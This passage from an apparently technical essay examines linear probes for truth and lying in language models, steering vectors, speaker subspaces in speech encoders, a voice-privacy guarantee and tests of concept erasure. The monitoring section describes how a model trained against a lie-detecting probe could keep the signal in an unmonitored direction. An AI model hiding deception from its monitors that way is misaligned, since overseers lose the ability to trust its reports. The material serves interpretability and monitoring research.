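In another experiment, they found five perpendicular directions, each of which separated true from false in every domain. They took each direction from a classifier's weights, removed it, and trained the next classifier on what remained. The five directions are weaker evidence of redundancy than they seem because, as in the earlier example of two noisy copies, each new classifier may only pick up what the last one left of a single difference.

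Researchers also have to decide what counts as a lie. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for statements that the model believes to be false, and avoid defining "deception" because it usually involves intent. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a lie relative to the beliefs of the model's default assistant character. By that definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says that the Earth is flat, even though the flat-earther would believe it. So the measured separation depends on the definition, as it does with accent.

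Correlations in the training data also cause problems for probes. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight linear probes from earlier work on 8,916 responses by three language models. The models answered questions with and without playing a character, such as a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed, especially when true and false answers appeared under the same instructions.

To find out why, they built three datasets in which truth conflicts with some other property. In one, the question is "What is 7 + 6?" and the answer should be in square brackets. The right answer appears as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]", so a probe that detects obedience to instructions will rate the wrong answer as more truthful. In the second dataset, truth conflicts with how likely an answer is, and in the third, with what a character believes. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.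 The balance of speakers and phones in LibriSpeech largely avoids this problem.

Better data solved much of the problem. A new linear probe, trained on simple facts that included answers conflicting with instructions, passed all three tests. The earlier failures therefore show that researchers had trouble finding a direction for truth, not that the models confuse truth with obedience. This weakens the third step of the cautious argument, because a model can have a usable direction for a concept that is hard to isolate in the data.

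### From a working direction to a location

Steering may seem better evidence than probing, because a change in the output shows that the vector had an effect. But different vectors can have the same effect. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the model's internal vector into a change in its output. Adding v changes the output by about Jv. If v₀ is a vector for which Jv₀ = 0, then

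J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v + v₀ steers the model in the same way as v. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that steering alone can't identify a unique direction for a concept. The matrix J depends on the prompt, however, so the argument applies across prompts only if some v₀ has no effect on any of them.

They tested five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in two language models. For each trait, they made one vector from the difference between contrasting prompts and another by principal component analysis. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. A small difference could also mean that neither vector had much effect, and that would be the simplest explanation for a pair with a cosine of −0.54. But the general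 result agrees with Braun's comparison of steering vectors from different types of prompt.

A critic could still object that speech encoders are a poor guide to language models. The base version of HuBERT represents each frame with 768 numbers, while Llama-3.3-70B uses 8,192 per token. Speech is also a continuous signal, and the voice is present whenever someone is talking. This gives a network many places to keep traces of the voice, whereas a lie is usually confined to particular statements.

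The training goals also differ. HuBERT's task does little to encourage a general representation of what distinguishes people, but a model that predicts human writing may need to represent whether a statement is true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions emerge only in more capable language models, so a weakness of small speech encoders might disappear in larger models.

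How often a feature appears in the training data may also matter. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues in which language models represented a relation linearly when its pairs often occurred together in the training text, as countries and capitals do, but not when the pairs were rarer, such as companies and their chief executives. Phones and voices are present in all speech, while evidence of a writer's hidden intent is presumably rare in text.

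These differences make it risky to predict a language model's structure from HuBERT's. Direct results from language models avoid this problem. In both BERT and Llama-3.3-70B, probes could read a concept from a subspace that did not contain all the information about it. The speech experiments are therefore more useful for deciding what to test in language models than for predicting the results.

### The hopeful argument

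The same speech experiments also support a more hopeful view of larger models. No one trained HuBERT, WavLM or wav2vec 2.0 to separate speakers from phones, yet the two subspaces were nearly orthogonal in every model and language tested. Removing the speaker directions barely degraded the phone information. If networks tend to represent independent concepts in nearly orthogonal subspaces, language models may do the same with many of theirs.

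Near-orthogonality is useful even without containment. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that a linear map that removes one direction and leaves another unchanged must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. For 0.13, the average that Liu and colleagues found in CPC-big, the factor is 1.01, so the removal costs almost nothing. It is 1.41 at an angle of 45 degrees and 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9, and noise along the stretched directions grows by the same amount. The formula covers only a pair of directions, though, and small overlaps with many phone directions can add up.

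Truth directions may also be less scattered than they first seemed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most truth probes for different tasks were nearly orthogonal, although it applied that description to any cosine below 0.5. Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is misleading here, because it gives the same weight to dimensions that hardly vary as to those that vary a lot. They use a version weighted by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

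wᵀΣu / √(wᵀΣw · uᵀΣu)

Suppose a model's vectors have a standard deviation of 1 in one dimension and 0.01 in another. Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) give almost identical readings, because the second dimension hardly varies. Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests they are nearly opposite, while their cosine weighted by each dimension's variance is 0.998. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between kinds of data, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

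Useful control doesn't need perfect separation. LinearVC produces convincing voices from vectors that clearly identify the source speaker, and adding one vector can control whether a language model refuses requests. The hopeful argument is about disentanglement and control, so it is compatible with the cautious argument, which is about containment.

### A privacy guarantee that assumes separation

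Containment matters most when a guarantee depends on it. *DP-VOXLET* (Ngong, D'Iorio and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that hides a speaker's identity. The system splits a recording into a speaker embedding and a content code, shortens the embedding if it is longer than a limit U, adds random noise with a standard deviation of U/μ, and synthesises speech from the noisy embedding and the content code. A smaller μ means more noise and more privacy.

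The guarantee is a form of differential privacy, which limits what any attacker can learn from an output, whatever else the attacker knows. It compares two people whose recordings have the same content code. If an attacker who tries to tell them apart makes one kind of error at a rate of α, the rate of the other kind must be at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. Setting the two error rates equal gives a lower bound on the equal error rate (EER):

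EER ≥ Φ(−μ/2)

The calculation assumes that two embeddings are never more than U apart, but two vectors of length U are 2U apart if they point in opposite directions. Allowing for this doubles μ in the formula and weakens the bound to Φ(−μ). The table compares both bounds with the EERs that Ngong and colleagues measured on LibriSpeech, using an attacker trained on anonymised speech. All the EERs are percentages.

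| μ | Bound for distance U | Bound for distance 2U | Measured EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9 | 2.3 | 34.0 |
| 1 | 30.9 | 15.9 | 37.3 |
| 0.5 | 40.1 | 30.9 | 36.8 |
| 0.2 | 46.0 | 42.1 | 39.2 |
| 0.1 | 48.0 | 46.0 | 41.2 |

At the two strongest settings, the attacker does better than even the weaker bound allows. Each figure comes from a single run, but the most likely explanation is that the speaker's identity also reaches the output through the content code. The words themselves probably reveal little about the speaker, because the challenge's standard attacker had an EER of 48.2% when only the words remained. Timing and intonation are more likely sources, since anonymisation systems of this kind aim to preserve them.

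Ngong and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the content code being free of identity, and that this assumption is impossible to prove. They state it in two ways. The first is that an attacker who has only the content code can't do better than chance at identifying the speaker. This is false for LibriSpeech, whose readers can be recognised by their words. The second is that two people who express the same content get the same code. This could be true, but the guarantee would then protect only people's voices and not what they choose to say, because it compares people with identical content.

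The system is still useful. Its strongest setting raised the EER from 4.6% without noise to 41.2%, while the word error rate stayed below 4%. Only 6 of the 36 systems submitted to the 2024 VoicePrivacy challenge had an EER above 40%. But the evidence for this protection is the measured EER, which a better attacker could lower.

### What monitoring, steering and removal require

A monitor that reads a direction requires much less than a privacy guarantee does, because the concept only has to be decodable in the situations where the monitor will run, even if it is also encoded elsewhere in the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes on large language models from 2026 detect knowing falsehoods well, in some tests better than monitors that read only the visible transcript.

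Redundancy becomes a problem if developers train a model to avoid setting off its monitor. The model might remove the signal from the monitored direction but keep it in another, much as Chou and colleagues' encoder learned to defeat one speaker classifier but not a later one.

A direction that works well for monitoring may work poorly for steering. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to a smaller Llama model as it answered factual questions, and measured how strongly the model favoured the right answer as a difference in log-probability. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the direction that worked across all domains lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and testing on factual questions favours directions that came from factual data.

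| Use | What it requires | What it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a concept | A signal that a probe can read in new cases | Copies of the signal elsewhere |
| Steering a behaviour | A vector that changes the output as intended, with few side effects | Other vectors that work equally well |
| Showing where a model represents a concept | Containment, and evidence that later layers use the subspace | Some overlap with other concepts |
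| Guaranteeing removal | A remainder from which no method can recover the concept, even for new classes | Some damage to other concepts |

### Checks for a claim of separation

The most direct test of containment is to remove the proposed subspace and train a new probe, preferably a non-linear one, on the remainder. A successful probe, a right angle or a working steering vector is not enough to establish it. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) ran the removal test on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, erasing three concepts: the gender of the person in a biography, the safety of a response, and sycophancy.

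After LEACE, a new non-linear probe was still, on average, about 18 points more accurate than always giving the most common answer. Only 5 of the 39 model-concept pairs came within half a point of that baseline. Linear erasure was enough for sycophancy, so the average leakage for gender and safety must be higher than 18 points. Sycophancy is the closest of the three to honesty, so this result is evidence against the assumption that such concepts are always harder to contain. But the sycophancy test used new examples of the same kind as the erasure, so it doesn't show that the result would hold for new kinds of sycophancy.

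Avitan and colleagues' own method repeatedly trains a non-linear probe and moves each vector to weaken the probe's prediction, but only in directions in which similar, unedited vectors vary. When they limited the loss of accuracy on a second concept to three points, 37 combinations met the limit, and their average leakage was zero. They present this as a measurement, not a guarantee. A different kind of probe might recover more, because similar probes guided the erasure and measured its success, and the researchers chose the stopping point by the measured leakage.

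Using several kinds of probe makes this less likely. Simai and colleagues tested their erased vectors with a neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a vector according to the most similar examples. On one dataset, where always guessing the most common answer was right 50.1% of the time, the network reached 52.9% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%. If they had used only the network, they would have missed more than half of the leakage.

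Testing probes on new classes and new kinds of example is a separate check. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Probes from layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer Llama model were nearly perfect on similar sentences. But their AUROC was close to 0 on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", so they ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones. A probe that detected whether the city and the country belong together would make this mistake. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence, so testing only one layer could have suggested either that truth probes generalize to negation or that they don't.

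Researchers should also run the rest of the network on the edited vectors, because later layers can rebuild what an earlier edit removed, as they did with gender in speech recognisers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) examines language models after unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge. It trains a small decoder on every layer and measures how much of the sensitive text the decoder can recover, a stricter test than having a classifier choose between a few answers. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that supposedly erased knowledge stayed in a network's weights and returned after further training, even on other data. It leaves open whether the same happens in larger models.

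Samanta and colleagues studied how a feature can remain in a network that no longer outputs it, using an autoencoder that compresses 16 features into four numbers. They placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions and, with the encoder fixed, trained the network to stop outputting B. The AUROC of the output for B was then 0.505, about chance. Restoring one number, the constant added just before the output, raised it to 0.815, so B was still encoded and the training had only suppressed its output. Deleting B's direction removed B but more than doubled the error for A. When the encoder could change as well, restoring the constant no longer worked, though more flexible probes still found traces of B.

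Finally, the dependence between concepts in the data determines how much leakage even a perfect model would show. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) accounts for this by training a separate concept probe within each class of the task. Applied to the biographies, the method would test for gender among nurses alone, then among surgeons. Everyone in each group has the same profession, so profession can't reveal gender, and any gender information the probe still detects must come from something else in the vectors.
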